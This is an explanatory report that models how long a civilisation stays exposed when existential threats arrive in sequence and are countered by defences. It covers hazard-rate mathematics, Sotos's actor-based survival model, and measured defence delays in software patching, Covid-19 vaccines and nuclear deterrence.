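# How long a civilisation stays exposed when existential threats arrive and are countered in sequence

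## Exposure, hazard and elapsed time

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or an equally complete and permanent loss of its prospects. A pandemic that killed half the world's people would not count if the survivors rebuilt. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are the usual examples of technologies that might cause such a catastrophe. The danger from each technology need not be permanent, because people also build defences such as vaccines, treaties and systems for detecting an attack. If several dangerous technologies arrive over time and each eventually meets a defence that works, the civilisation's total time exposed and its chance of survival depend on how long each danger lasts, how severe it is, and whether the dangers overlap.

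### One perilous period or many

Most writing on the subject has dealt with a single dangerous period, still known by the name the astronomer Carl Sagan gave it, "the time of perils". In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) suggested that on many planets a species might discover science, very quickly build devices that can alter its whole world, and then either limit their use and pass safely through this period or perish. He took Earth's critical moment to be a few centuries long, centred on the present. He estimated that someone arriving at a random date in the planet's 4.5-billion-year history would have less than one chance in 10 million of landing in it.

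The idea of a "time of perils" is older than the phrase. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economics paper on whether faster technological progress makes catastrophe more likely, name the philosophers Derek Parfit (1984) and Toby Ord (2020) among those who stressed what such a period would mean for anyone concerned with the distant future. In this literature, the hypothesis usually says that existential risk is high now and that it will become very low if humanity survives for some limited time. The EA Forum's *Time of perils*, a reference entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, includes only the first claim in its definition. The second claim matters a great deal, because a high risk that never fell would leave almost no chance of a long future. Philosophers and economists dispute whether it is true.

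Sagan's single period already contained several dangers, which he dated. Chemists invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators, in the 1920s and 1930s. In 1974 scientists discovered that they attack the ozone layer, and about fifteen years later a worldwide ban on producing them was coming into effect. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but on Sagan's account nobody understood the global consequences of a thermonuclear war until 1983, and by 1992 governments were dismantling large numbers of warheads. He also listed fossil fuels, the combination of biological warfare with molecular biology, the mass extinction of other species, and the technology for deflecting asteroids, which could also steer one towards Earth. He inferred from the dates that other dangers of our own making probably remained undiscovered, some of them perhaps worse.

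Sotos (2018), a physician, argues in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* that a long period of danger can consist of many consecutive short ones, each involving a different form of attack and ending when a defence against it is developed. The paper presents a mathematical model of how long such civilisations survive. Sotos was responding to the objection that no technology could stay dangerous for thousands or millions of years without somebody developing a defence. On his account, a civilisation may remain in danger for that long even if every defence succeeds, because new forms of attack keep appearing.

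Sotos counts a wider class of disasters than Sagan or Parfit. In his model a civilisation "ends" when it can no longer communicate across interstellar distances, which could happen with many people still alive. He notes that extinction could be used as the endpoint instead, as long as it is used consistently. The arithmetic below is the same for either endpoint, but each requires different probabilities.

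### Hazard rate and survival

The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. If 1,000 identical civilisations each face a hazard of 1 percent a year, about ten fall in the first year. Once only 500 remain, about five fall in the next year. The yearly losses have halved, but each remaining civilisation still faces a hazard of 1 percent, because the rate is calculated only among those that have survived so far.

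To get from the hazard rate to the chance of survival, let $S(t)$ be the probability that catastrophe has not happened by time $t$, with $S(0)=1$, and let $\delta(t)$ be the hazard rate. In a short interval the survival probability falls by the hazard times whatever probability is left, so

$$\delta(t) = -\frac{S'(t)}{S(t)}.$$

The right-hand side is the rate at which the logarithm of $S$ falls. Adding it up from time 0 to time $t$ and undoing the logarithm gives the survival formula:

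$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t \delta(s)\,ds\right).$$

This derivation is standard in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times until an event. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the same derivation for use in machine learning. The integral is the cumulative risk, which is the area under the curve on a graph of the hazard rate against time.

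If the hazard is 0.2 percent a year for 100 years and then 0.05 percent a year for 200 years, the cumulative risk is 0.002 × 100 + 0.0005 × 200 = 0.3. The probability of surviving all 300 years is $e^{-0.3}$, or about 74 percent. The probability of catastrophe is about 26 percent rather than 30 percent because the later hazard applies only if the civilisation has survived until then. Cumulative risk is not a probability and can exceed 1. For example, a cumulative risk of 2 gives a survival probability of about 13.5 percent.

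With a constant hazard the formula reduces to $e^{-\delta t}$, and small yearly risks accumulate over long periods. At 0.1 percent a year, a civilisation has a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, a 37 percent chance of lasting a millennium, and a less than one in 20,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. If the hazard is constant and known, past survival does not improve these odds. A civilisation that has survived its first thousand years has the same 37 percent chance of surviving the next thousand.

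It follows, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, that a civilisation has some chance of escaping catastrophe for good only if its cumulative risk over all future time is finite. Roughly, the hazard has to keep falling towards zero, fast enough to keep that total finite. They set natural disasters aside, and treat a civilisation that avoids destroying itself as one that lasts until nature ends it, because the natural hazard is small. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019), whose estimate they use, put it below one in 870,000 a year, based on the record of large natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species. Over a thousand years that upper bound comes to a little more than 0.1 percent. This report calls this natural hazard background risk, meaning the hazard still present when no technological threat is open.

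### Exposure windows on a timeline

An exposure window is the period from when a threat can first be used or triggered until a defence against it works. It opens when the danger begins, even if nobody discovers the danger until later. If the production ban counts as the defence, the CFC window lasted about sixty years on Sagan's dates, and nobody knew of the danger for roughly the first forty. It also overlapped with the nuclear window from 1945.

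A safe interval is a period in which no window is open, though the background risk never goes away. Exposed time is the total time during which at least one window is open, and elapsed time is the calendar time from the first threat to the date in question, including safe intervals.

Three invented threats show how these quantities differ. Threat A opens in year 0 and closes in year 50. Threat B opens in year 30 and closes in year 90. Threat C opens in year 130 and closes in year 170. The windows last 50, 60 and 40 years, which add up to 150. Exposed time is only 130 years, because A and B overlap from year 30 to year 50 and those twenty years count once. Elapsed time is 170 years, because it also includes the forty safe years between B and C.

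In this example, each threat carries a hazard of 0.1 percent a year while its window is open, the hazards add when two windows overlap, and background risk is left out.

| Years | Open threats | Length (years) | Hazard per year | Added to cumulative risk | Survival probability at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | A | 30 | 0.1% | 0.03 | 97.0% |
| 30–50 | A and B | 20 | 0.2% | 0.04 | 93.2% |
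| 50–90 | B | 40 | 0.1% | 0.04 | 89.6% |
| 90–130 | none | 40 | 0 | 0 | 89.6% |
| 130–170 | C | 40 | 0.1% | 0.04 | 86.1% |

The total is 0.15, the sum of the windows (150 years) multiplied by the hazard of 0.1 percent a year. Multiplying the same hazard by exposed time gives 0.13 and a survival probability of 87.8 percent, which is too high because it counts years 30 to 50 only once, although two threats were present. Using elapsed time gives 0.17 and 84.4 percent, which is too low because it includes forty years in which nothing threatened the civilisation. These errors are modest because the hazard is small. They grow with the hazard and with the amount of overlap or safe time.

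The sum of the windows determines survival here only because the three threats are equally dangerous and their hazards add. If B were ten times as dangerous as the others, each year of exposure to it would have to count ten times as much. If the same few people controlled A and B, the two together might add less danger than two separate threats would, and the simple sum would then overstate the risk.

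Exposed time measures how long the civilisation has lived with at least one threat that could end it. Elapsed time is needed to compare the series with other processes that unfold over calendar time, such as economic growth or the settlement of other planets. Exposed time can never be longer than elapsed time or the sum of the windows, but either of those two can be the larger. If three threats all stay open through the same century, their windows sum to 300 years, while exposed time and elapsed time are both 100 years. All three figures are equal only when each threat opens at the moment the previous one closes.

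Windows of this kind are a simplification. In the table, the hazard jumps when a threat appears and drops to zero when the defence works, whereas a real defence would probably reduce the danger gradually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model has no separate threats. It treats the hazard as a smooth function of the overall level of technology, which includes both dangerous abilities, such as engineering a pathogen, and protective ones, such as detecting a new disease early. This is more realistic about gradual change, but one cannot tell from it which threat is responsible for which part of the risk, or how long any single defence took. Windows are therefore more useful for studying threats that arrive in sequence, even though they are cruder.

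### State risk and step risk

Some dangers build up with time, as assumed so far, but others do not. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits this distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), but notes that another philosopher, Nick Beckstead, had mentioned it in 2013. A civilisation runs a state risk for as long as it remains in some condition. The entry gives the example of asteroids. If they cannot be deflected, one of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, or transition risk, is run once, when a civilisation passes to a new condition, and the size of the risk does not in general depend on how long the passage takes.

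There is always some reason to end a state risk sooner, but whether to hurry or wait on a step risk depends on the case.

In the survival formula, a one-time step risk of probability $q$ multiplies a civilisation's survival probability by $1-q$, which is the same as adding $-\ln(1-q)$ to cumulative risk. Suppose that in the timeline above, the first test of the technology behind threat C carried a 5 percent chance of immediate catastrophe. Survival to year 170 would drop from 86.1 percent to 81.8 percent. Halving the length of all three windows would then raise it to about 88 percent, but building defences faster could not raise it above 95 percent, because the test carries the same risk however short the windows are.

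In conference slides on the same work, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) distinguish state risk, where the hazard depends on the level of technology, from transition risk, where it depends on how fast that level is rising and is zero if technology stands still. In the simplest case, the transition hazard is proportional to the speed of development. Developing a technology twice as fast then doubles the hazard but halves the time spent under it, so the total risk is unchanged.

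Sorting actual threats into state risks and step risks is harder than defining the two classes. The EA Forum entry associates state risks with natural disasters and step risks with human technology, naming artificial intelligence as perhaps the clearest step risk. It then argues that, since most existential risk comes from human activity, most of it probably comes from transitions. That inference looks too quick, because human activity also creates state risks. Nuclear arsenals, for example, have posed a danger in every year since governments built them. Sotos likewise gives each person or group able to end civilisation a fixed probability of doing so per year, which makes his biological threats state risks. One technology can also carry both kinds of risk. A single experiment in an advanced virology laboratory might release a dangerous pathogen, which is a step risk. If the experiment goes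 safely and the method spreads to thousands of other laboratories, the danger of misuse is a state risk that lasts until there is a defence.

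## A single threat, from first danger to working defence

Once a dangerous method has spread to thousands of laboratories, the yearly risk depends on how many people could misuse it and how likely each of them is to do so. Sotos models this with two numbers, E and P. E is the number of actors, individuals or groups, able to end civilisation. P is each actor's probability of doing so in a given year. It covers every step from forming the intention to succeeding, so a failed attempt does not count.

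### From E and P to a survival time

In any one year, each actor leaves civilisation standing with probability $1-P$. If the actors behave independently, the probability that all of them do so is $(1-P)$ multiplied by itself E times. To last $y$ years, civilisation has to get through $y$ such years in a row, so the probability that it still exists after $y$ years of exposure is

$$C(y) = (1-P)^{Ey}.$$

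When P is small, $\ln(1-P)$ is almost exactly $-P$, and the formula becomes $e^{-EPy}$. This is the survival formula for a constant hazard rate of EP per year.

Sotos sums up the curve with two figures named after a measure in toxicology, where the LD50 of a poison is the dose that kills half of the test animals. Here the dose is time. The LD50 is the exposed time after which the probability that civilisation has ended reaches 50 percent. Setting $C(y)$ to 0.5 and solving for $y$ gives

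$$\text{LD50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{E\,\ln(1-P)} \approx \frac{0.7}{EP}.$$

The LD01 is the time at which that probability reaches 1 percent. Replacing 0.5 with 0.99 in the formula for the LD50 gives about 0.01/(EP), or roughly one seventieth of the LD50.

If 10,000 people (E) can each end civilisation, and each has a one in 10 million chance of doing so in any year (P), then EP is 0.001. The chance that civilisation has ended reaches 1% after about 10 years (the LD01) and 50% after about 700 years (the LD50). The average survival time is 1/(EP), or 1,000 years. Sotos treats this as an upper limit on how long a technical civilisation lasts, since other dangers could only shorten it.

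With P held at one in 10 million, the times change with E as follows.

| Actors able to end civilisation (E) | Hazard per year (EP) | LD50 | LD01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 6,900 years | 100 years |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 690 years | 10 years |
| 100,000 | 1% | 69 years | 1 year |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 7 years | 5 weeks |

Only the product of E and P affects survival. A hundred people who each have a yearly probability of one in 100,000 are as dangerous as the 10,000 people in the example. Halving the number of people with access to a technology therefore gains as much time as halving the probability that each of them misuses it, provided those who lose access are no more and no less dangerous than the rest.

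### When more people acquire the ability

E is unlikely to stay fixed, because techniques become cheaper and more people learn them. Suppose that E grows at a steady rate $g$ per year. The hazard then grows at the same rate, and the cumulative risk after $t$ years is $EP(e^{gt}-1)/g$, with E taken at its starting value. The time at which the probability of survival falls to one half is

$$t_{50} = \frac{1}{g}\,\ln\left(1 + g \times \text{LD50}\right),$$

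where the LD50 on the right is the one calculated without growth. An LD50 of 600 years and growth of 1 percent a year give $\ln(7)/0.01$, or about 195 years. So a growth rate that would be slow for a scientific field removes two-thirds of the time.

The same formula works for the LD01, with a very different result.

| Growth in E per year | LD50 | LD01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 years | 8.7 years |
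| 1% | 195 years | 8.3 years |
| 3% | 98 years | 7.7 years |
| 10% | 41 years | 6.3 years |

Growth of 10 percent a year cuts the LD50 by more than nine-tenths but the LD01 by only about a quarter, because the LD01 is reached before growth has had much time to compound. The present values of E and P therefore give a fair estimate of how soon a defence is needed, whereas an estimate of the median survival time depends heavily on guesses about the next century.

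This holds only if many people have the ability at the outset. A new method more often starts in one laboratory and spreads. If nobody can use it in year 0 and 1,000 more people gain the ability each year, with P still at one in 10 million, the cumulative risk grows with the square of the time. It reaches about 0.12 percent if a defence arrives after five years and 0.5 percent if it arrives after ten. Removing a year of exposure late in the window therefore avoids more risk than removing one near the beginning, when hardly anyone has the method.

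### Where the values come from

Sotos estimated E for biotechnology from the number of people whose work is listed in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. He concluded that the median survival time of human civilisation is between decades and centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about P. That corresponds to a hazard of roughly 0.1% to a few percent a year in the table above.

Authorship is a weak proxy for the ability to end civilisation. A paper may list twelve authors, including a statistician and a physician who recruited the patients, and perhaps only two of the twelve could repeat the laboratory work. Even those two may lack the other skills, money and equipment needed to end civilisation. The count also leaves out people who have never published but may have the skills, such as technicians, students and staff in companies or military laboratories. These errors push the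 count in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Any remaining error changes the LD50 by the same factor. If 100,000 authors are counted as capable but only one in a hundred is, the LD50 at the P used above is 6,900 years instead of 69.

The count of authors is more useful for showing a trend. If the number of authors in a field doubles in ten years, the number of capable people has probably grown too. But even this link could break if automation lets people act without the training that leads to publication.

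P is even harder to estimate. Nobody has ever ended a civilisation, so there is no data on how often people with the means would do it. The figure of one in 10 million per year is an assumption. Statistics on murder or terrorism are of limited help because most killers want most people to survive.

Uncertainty about P changes the survival curve as well as making it less precise. Suppose that P is equally likely to be $10^{-8}$ or $1.9 \times 10^{-7}$, which average $10^{-7}$, and that E is 10,000. Civilisation then has a 93 percent chance of lasting 700 years under the low value and a 26 percent chance under the high value. The average is 60 percent, compared with 50 percent if P were known to be $10^{-7}$. Over ten years, the two calculations differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The LD01 is again the steadier of Sotos's two figures, though its accuracy still depends on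 the average value of P used to calculate it.

A further assumption is that actors act independently. If one attempt inspires others, dangerous years will cluster. Ten members of a group who would only ever act together should be counted as one actor.

The mathematician Cooper (2013) argued before Sotos that widespread biotechnology could be fatal to civilisations in general. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, he claimed that every community of organisms that reaches its space-faring age will almost immediately use its computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and will then destroy itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. He offered this as a reason why nobody has found other civilisations, and also discussed how humanity might protect itself in the short term.

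In Sotos's terms, Cooper claims that E becomes large soon after computers appear and that P is above zero. If both stay that way and no defence is ever found, catastrophe is eventually certain. Its timing depends entirely on the product of E and P. With P at one in 10 million, half of all such civilisations would be gone within ten years if 700,000 people had the ability, but only after a thousand years if 7,000 people had it. Cooper's "every" also requires prevention to fail everywhere, which is a much stronger claim than that prevention is difficult.

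### What closes a window

A defence closes the window by bringing EP close to zero. It may keep people from acquiring the ability, as controls on nuclear material are meant to do, or make attempts fail, as a vaccine might. Before it can do either, somebody has to invent it and test it. Then manufacturers have to produce enough of it, it has to reach the people or machines that need it, and they have to use it in time.

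If these stages follow one another, their lengths add up. Suppose that invention takes two years, testing one, production two and distribution five. Doubling the speed of invention shortens the window from ten years to nine, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. Doubling the speed of distribution would save two and a half years. Stages can also overlap. For example, a manufacturer may start production before the tests are finished, even though it may have to throw the product away.

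A defence has to meet two time limits. A society has years to prepare it before anyone attacks, and Sotos's LD01 measures how many. Once an attack has begun, there may be only days or weeks to use what has been prepared. The window closes when the whole response is faster than the attack, so a vaccine that researchers can design and deliver within a year of an outbreak is too slow for a pathogen that would do its damage in two months.

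Sotos proposes comparing the LD01 with the time a defence takes. If the defence takes less time than the LD01, the risk from that threat stays below 1 percent. In his main example, 10,000 people have the ability and the limit is ten years. If 100,000 people had it, the limit would be one year. The 1 percent tolerance is a choice, and it may be too generous for an outcome this bad. A tolerance of 0.1 percent would cut the ten-year limit to one year and the one-year limit to five weeks. The comparison also covers only one threat, and risks that are tolerable singly can become intolerable when several windows follow one another.

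Sotos points out that a defence against a particular form of attack may be impossible, in which case civilisation stays exposed until it ends or people lose or give up the technology. Even a small chance of this can add more risk than the ordinary delay in developing a defence. Suppose a threat carries a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, with a 95 percent chance that a defence arrives after ten years and a 5 percent chance that none ever does. Over 700 years, the first possibility contributes about 0.9 percentage points of risk and the second about 2.5. Developing defences faster could remove most of the first risk but none of the second.

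A partial defence that stops nine attacks in ten lowers the hazard in the main example from 0.1 to 0.01 percent a year and raises the LD01 from ten years to a hundred. The civilisation then has much more time to find a better defence but is still exposed in the meantime.

### Measured delays in software

Sotos draws an analogy with computer security, where attackers look for flaws in programs and defenders repair, or patch, them. Researchers have measured the delays in thousands of cases. Their results range from days to years, mainly because they start and end their measurements at different events.

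A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a study for the American research institute RAND, analysed 207 exploits, or working methods of using such flaws, from 2002 to 2016. The exploits came from one private research group, which served as a proxy for a nation-state. The flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, measured, according to Defense Daily, from first private discovery to public disclosure. A quarter lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter more than 9.53 years. Developing the exploits was much quicker, with over 70 percent taking a month or less.

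Ablon cautioned that the results apply only to similar datasets. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a commentary on the study, called the dataset small and potentially idiosyncratic. More importantly, it noted that RAND measured how often flaws became public, whereas critics of secrecy mostly want to know how often a hostile intelligence service finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. In Sotos's terms, the study measured the length of the window but could not measure E.

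A measure of the whole exposure window should start even earlier, when the flaw first becomes usable. Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, did this for the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They studied 6,464 flaws and counted each one separately for every version it affected. The median time from the introduction of the faulty code to its fix was 1,976 days, or about 5.4 years, although they treat the starting dates as approximate. Fewer than one case in fifty ended within a month. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025), a study of other software collections, measured a similar interval, from the first release with the flaw to the first release without it, and found averages from 847 to 1,473 days, depending on the collection.

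Three-quarters of the Linux repairs changed no more than nine lines of code, and kernel developers usually prepare and accept a fix within hours or days of confirming a security flaw. Most of the 5.4 years therefore probably passed before anyone had identified the problem, with some further delay in carrying repairs over to older versions. Przymus and colleagues found that flaws rated critical lasted a median of 2,115 days, compared with 1,562 days for those rated low. A civilisation may likewise not counter its gravest threats first. The Linux developers could not, presumably because they had no way of ranking flaws they had not found.

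Studies that start the clock later find much shorter delays. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025), whose title refers to the public catalogue of known flaws, gives a median of 34 days for a fix to appear in the source code. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites earlier research on npm, a large collection of JavaScript code, where developers took an average of 11 days to fix reported flaws. In the equivalent collection for Python, developers dealt with about 41 percent of reported flaws only after they became public, with a median delay of two months.

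A fix does nothing until users install it. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, the telecommunications company Verizon found that the median time to patch a flaw fully had risen from 32 days to 43. The more than 13,000 organisations in its 2025 data fully repaired only 26 percent of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use, down from 38 percent a year earlier. Verizon also reported in its press release for the study, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), that attackers with AI tools had cut the time they need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. The last stage of the window can therefore be the most dangerous, because more attackers know about the flaw while many users remain unprotected.

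| What the figure counts | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code to fix, Linux kernel | median 5.4 years | Przymus and colleagues |
| First faulty release to first repaired release | average 2.3 to 4 years | *Open Source, Open Threats?* |
| Private discovery to public disclosure | average 6.9 years | Ablon |
| Time to a fix in the source code | median 34 days | *The Secret Life of CVEs* |
| Time to full patching by organisations | median 43 days | CyberScoop |

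Adding these rows together would not give a meaningful total, because they overlap and describe different software. But they suggest that finding the danger takes years, while fixing it and distributing the fix take weeks or months.

AI has recently sped up the search for software flaws. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic began using its model Claude Mythos Preview to search widely used software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. By its own count, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects by 22 May and knew of patches for 97 (quoted in Openwall, 2026). It was early to judge, since Anthropic follows a convention of waiting 90 days before making a flaw public, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. But five months into the programme, the security company VulnCheck still counted only 202 fixes, 0.8 percent of roughly 26,000 findings. Only 9.8 percent of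 the findings had reached the software's maintainers. People still had to check each finding and agree on a repair, which they could not do as fast as the model searched, so most of the delay had moved from finding flaws to checking and fixing them.

### Vaccines against Covid-19

The stages are easier to tell apart for Covid-19. Chinese scientists made the virus's genome public in the second week of January 2020, and Moderna had a design for its vaccine within days. Testing took most of the rest of the year. Britain's regulator authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, a little under eleven months after the genome's release. By November 2021, roughly twenty-two months after the release, about half of the world's people had received at least one dose, but in low-income countries fewer than one in ten had.

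Inventing the Covid-19 vaccines took days, testing them took most of a year, and producing and distributing them to half the world took another year. Governments shortened the total by paying for large-scale manufacturing before the trials had finished, so that the stages overlapped. Even so, Covid-19 had killed well over a million people by the first authorisation. The vaccines were a partial defence, since they prevented severe illness much better than they prevented infection.

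These figures measure the response to one virus that was already spreading. They show how much faster a response would have to be to close the window for pandemics in general, but not the length of that window, which opened long before 2020 and has not closed. Sotos's LD01 of ten years would leave ample time to build a faster system in advance, but a system that needs eleven months for its first authorised dose might be useless against a more lethal disease that spread as fast.

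Governments and drug companies have tried to shorten the response through the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of the recognition of a pandemic threat. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS) tracks their progress, and its *Fifth Implementation Report* gives a mixed account of 2025. Countries adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, the first global framework for fair access to preparedness and response. But deep cuts in health and research budgets and the closure of major US programmes disrupted work on new vaccines, tests and treatments, and IPPS warned that the mission still depends on a small set of funders.

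Meeting the target would cut the Covid-19 interval between genome and authorisation by about two-thirds. It would not by itself shorten the year that followed, in which manufacturers and health services had to reach billions of people. The setbacks of 2025 also show that a partly built defence can weaken, so exposure may rise again even when it has nearly ended.

### Nuclear weapons

No country has a defence that would stop a large nuclear attack. Existing interceptors might destroy a few missiles, but an attacker with hundreds could overwhelm them. Governments have instead relied on deterrence, arms control and limits on who obtains the weapons. All of these act on E or P, and E has stayed small, with nine states possessing nuclear weapons. But these measures have to keep working every year, and none would help after a launch.

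The world has had no full defence against nuclear weapons since 1945, a span of 81 years by 2026. Civilisation as a whole probably became exposed somewhat later, because the few bombs of the 1940s could not have ended it. The arsenals of the 1960s perhaps could have done so, though researchers disagree about whether even a full-scale nuclear war would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse.

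Survival so far does not show that the hazard is low. Civilisation would have had a 92 percent chance of surviving the 81 years to 2026 at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, and still a 44 percent chance at 1 percent a year. Surviving that long is strong evidence only against hazards of about 4 percent a year or more, which would have left less than a one-in-twenty chance of doing so.

### Why these cases are not a sample

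Ideally, an estimate of how long defences against existential threats take would use a list of such threats chosen without regard to how they turned out. Software flaws are numerous enough for statistics, but almost none of them threatens civilisation, and developers can see and replace the faulty code, which few people could do with a pathogen. Covid-19 was never likely to cause extinction, and years of earlier research on related viruses had given vaccine designers a head start. Nobody chose it to get past existing defences, as someone might when designing a threat deliberately. Nuclear weapons are the closest example of an existential threat, but they are a single case, and their window of exposure is still open, so its length is at least 81 years.

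Survival also distorts the record, because a civilisation cannot collect such figures for a threat that destroyed it. If the deadliest threats are also the hardest to counter, past delays will understate how long a defence against them takes. The cases do show that the time to a defence can vary widely, and in the model a longer window means a higher risk. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the risk is about one in 8,500 over a window of 43 days and about one in 13 over a window of 81 years.

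## Threats one after another, and the safe intervals between them

Sotos's survival formula keeps E and P fixed for centuries or millennia, much longer than any one threat is likely to go uncountered. The formula can still apply if many short threats follow one another. In Sotos's extreme example, biotechnology makes a million different attacks possible, each takes a year to counter, and a new one becomes available whenever somebody defeats the last. The civilisation is then in danger for a million years. If E drops to zero for a while between attacks, the safe years lengthen the elapsed time without adding danger.

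Sotos makes this argument in a few sentences and does not model when new attacks appear or how long the intervals between them last. His notation can also confuse readers, because w stands for the joined-up period of danger here but for a window of galactic time in his expressions for the number of communicating civilisations and their lifetime.

### Why short periods can be joined

The joining itself is sound, because the survival probabilities of successive periods multiply. For two periods with the same E and P,

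$$(1-P)^{Ey_1} \times (1-P)^{Ey_2} = (1-P)^{E(y_1+y_2)}.$$

Ten windows of one year are therefore as dangerous as one window of ten years. E can also differ from threat to threat. Sotos measures exposure in entity-years, the number of capable actors multiplied by the years they have the ability, and survival depends on the total. With P at one in 10 million, civilisation has an even chance of ending within 6.9 million entity-years. Seven threats that each gave 50,000 people the ability for 20 years would add up to slightly more than that. P can vary too. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) shows that an actor with three times the usual P can count as three actors, as long as nobody's P is above about 0.1 a year.

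The argument holds with far fewer than a million attacks. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, about 35 threats lasting 20 years each would give civilisation an even chance of ending. In the 2021 paper, Sotos considers 30,000 molecular biologists who each have a one in a million chance per year of ending civilisation. The hazard is then 3 percent a year and the median survival time is 23 years, so civilisation would probably not outlast the second 20-year threat. For a civilisation to have at least an even chance of surviving a million years of continuous danger, the hazard must be below about one in 1.4 million a year.

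The step from many attacks to many windows is weaker, because one defence may counter many attacks. Filtering the air in buildings, for example, would help against a wide range of airborne pathogens. If each defence took a year and covered a thousand attacks, Sotos's million attacks would produce a thousand years of danger. Attacks may also become possible at the same time, so that their windows overlap. His million is an illustration, and the number of separate defences a civilisation has to develop matters more than the number of attacks.

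### Exposed time, elapsed time and survival

Sotos does not write out the general case, but it follows from the survival formula in a few lines. Number the threats from 1 to $n$ in order of appearance, and suppose that no two are open at once. Threat $i$ stays open for $w_i$ years and carries a hazard of $h_i$ per year. A gap of $g_i$ years then passes before the next threat appears, and $g_i$ is zero if the next one follows immediately. Background risk is $b$ per year throughout. Then

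$$\text{exposed time} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i, \qquad \text{elapsed time } T = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} g_i.$$

The hazard is $h_i + b$ while threat $i$ is open and $b$ in a safe interval. Adding it up over the whole series gives the probability of surviving to the end:

$$S = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i w_i - bT\right).$$

The gaps between threats appear only in $T$, so they affect survival only through background risk. If $b$ is zero, the chance of surviving all the threats is the same whether they follow without a break or come ten thousand years apart. Their order makes no difference either, provided that each threat's $h_i$ and $w_i$ don't depend on its place in the series.

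*Universal Doomsday* (2013), a paper on civilisations' prospects for long-term survival, has the same structure. It multiplies together the fractions of civilisations that survive each of N independent threats, without using the dates of the threats. In the notation above, each fraction is $e^{-h_i w_i}$. The paper has no estimates of the fractions, so it starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The average fraction is then one half, and a civilisation's chance of surviving N threats is $2^{-N}$, or about one in a thousand for ten threats. That figure follows from the starting assumption and is little guide to any real threat, but it shows how quickly the chance of survival falls when each threat is serious.

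Spacing is also irrelevant for step risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that if the future holds a fixed sequence of risky experiments, running them sooner does not change the probability of catastrophe.

### Ten threats in 200 years or in 920

In a hypothetical example, a civilisation faces ten threats, each for 20 years at a hazard of 0.2 percent a year. Each threat adds 0.04 to cumulative risk, so the total is 0.4 and the chance of surviving all ten is $e^{-0.4}$, or about 67 percent. The table compares a series with no safe intervals to one with nine safe intervals of 80 years, ignoring background risk for now.

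| | No intervals | Nine intervals of 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed time | 200 years | 200 years |
| Elapsed time | 200 years | 920 years |
| Chance of surviving to year 200 | 67% | 92% |
| Chance of surviving all ten threats | 67% | 67% |
| Average risk per century | 18% | 4% |

Each civilisation has about one chance in three of not surviving the ten threats, even though the second faces much less risk per century. The intervals between threats postpone catastrophe, which benefits the people who live in the meantime, but they do not reduce the chance that one of the threats will destroy the civilisation.

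If threats keep arriving at this pace, the civilisation is exposed for a fraction $f$ of the time, here one-fifth. It takes $y/f$ calendar years to accumulate $y$ years of exposure, so its median survival time is LD50/$f$ calendar years. At a hazard of 0.2 percent a year, the LD50 is 347 years of exposure, which gives about 1,730 calendar years. The exact median is 1,707 calendar years, during the eighteenth threat, because exposure comes in 20-year blocks rather than evenly.

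This shortcut fails for the LD01, which is five years at the same hazard. Dividing by $f$ would give 25 years, but civilisation is still exposed to the first threat in year five, so the cumulative risk reaches 1 percent then. Safe intervals can add centuries to the median survival time, but they don't give anyone more time to build the first defence.

A civilisation that counts its safe years as exposure can also set too low a limit on how dangerous its past threats could have been. Suppose that one has survived all 920 years, of which 200 were exposed. A hazard of 1.5 percent per exposed year would have given it a one-in-twenty chance of surviving, so its survival is strong evidence only against hazards higher than that. If it counted all 920 years as exposure, it would put the limit at about 0.3 percent a year, nearly five times too low.

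### How much background risk adds

Background risk accumulates in safe intervals as well as in exposure windows, so a long interval adds little risk only if the yearly risk is very small. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report by Muñoz Morán for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, presents a model that can be used to work out how small. In the model, high-risk periods called "great filters" alternate with low-risk ones, and each period has its own length and its own constant yearly risk. The worked example has a 100-year filter, a 500-year low-risk period, another 100-year filter, and a final low-risk period of 10,100 years.

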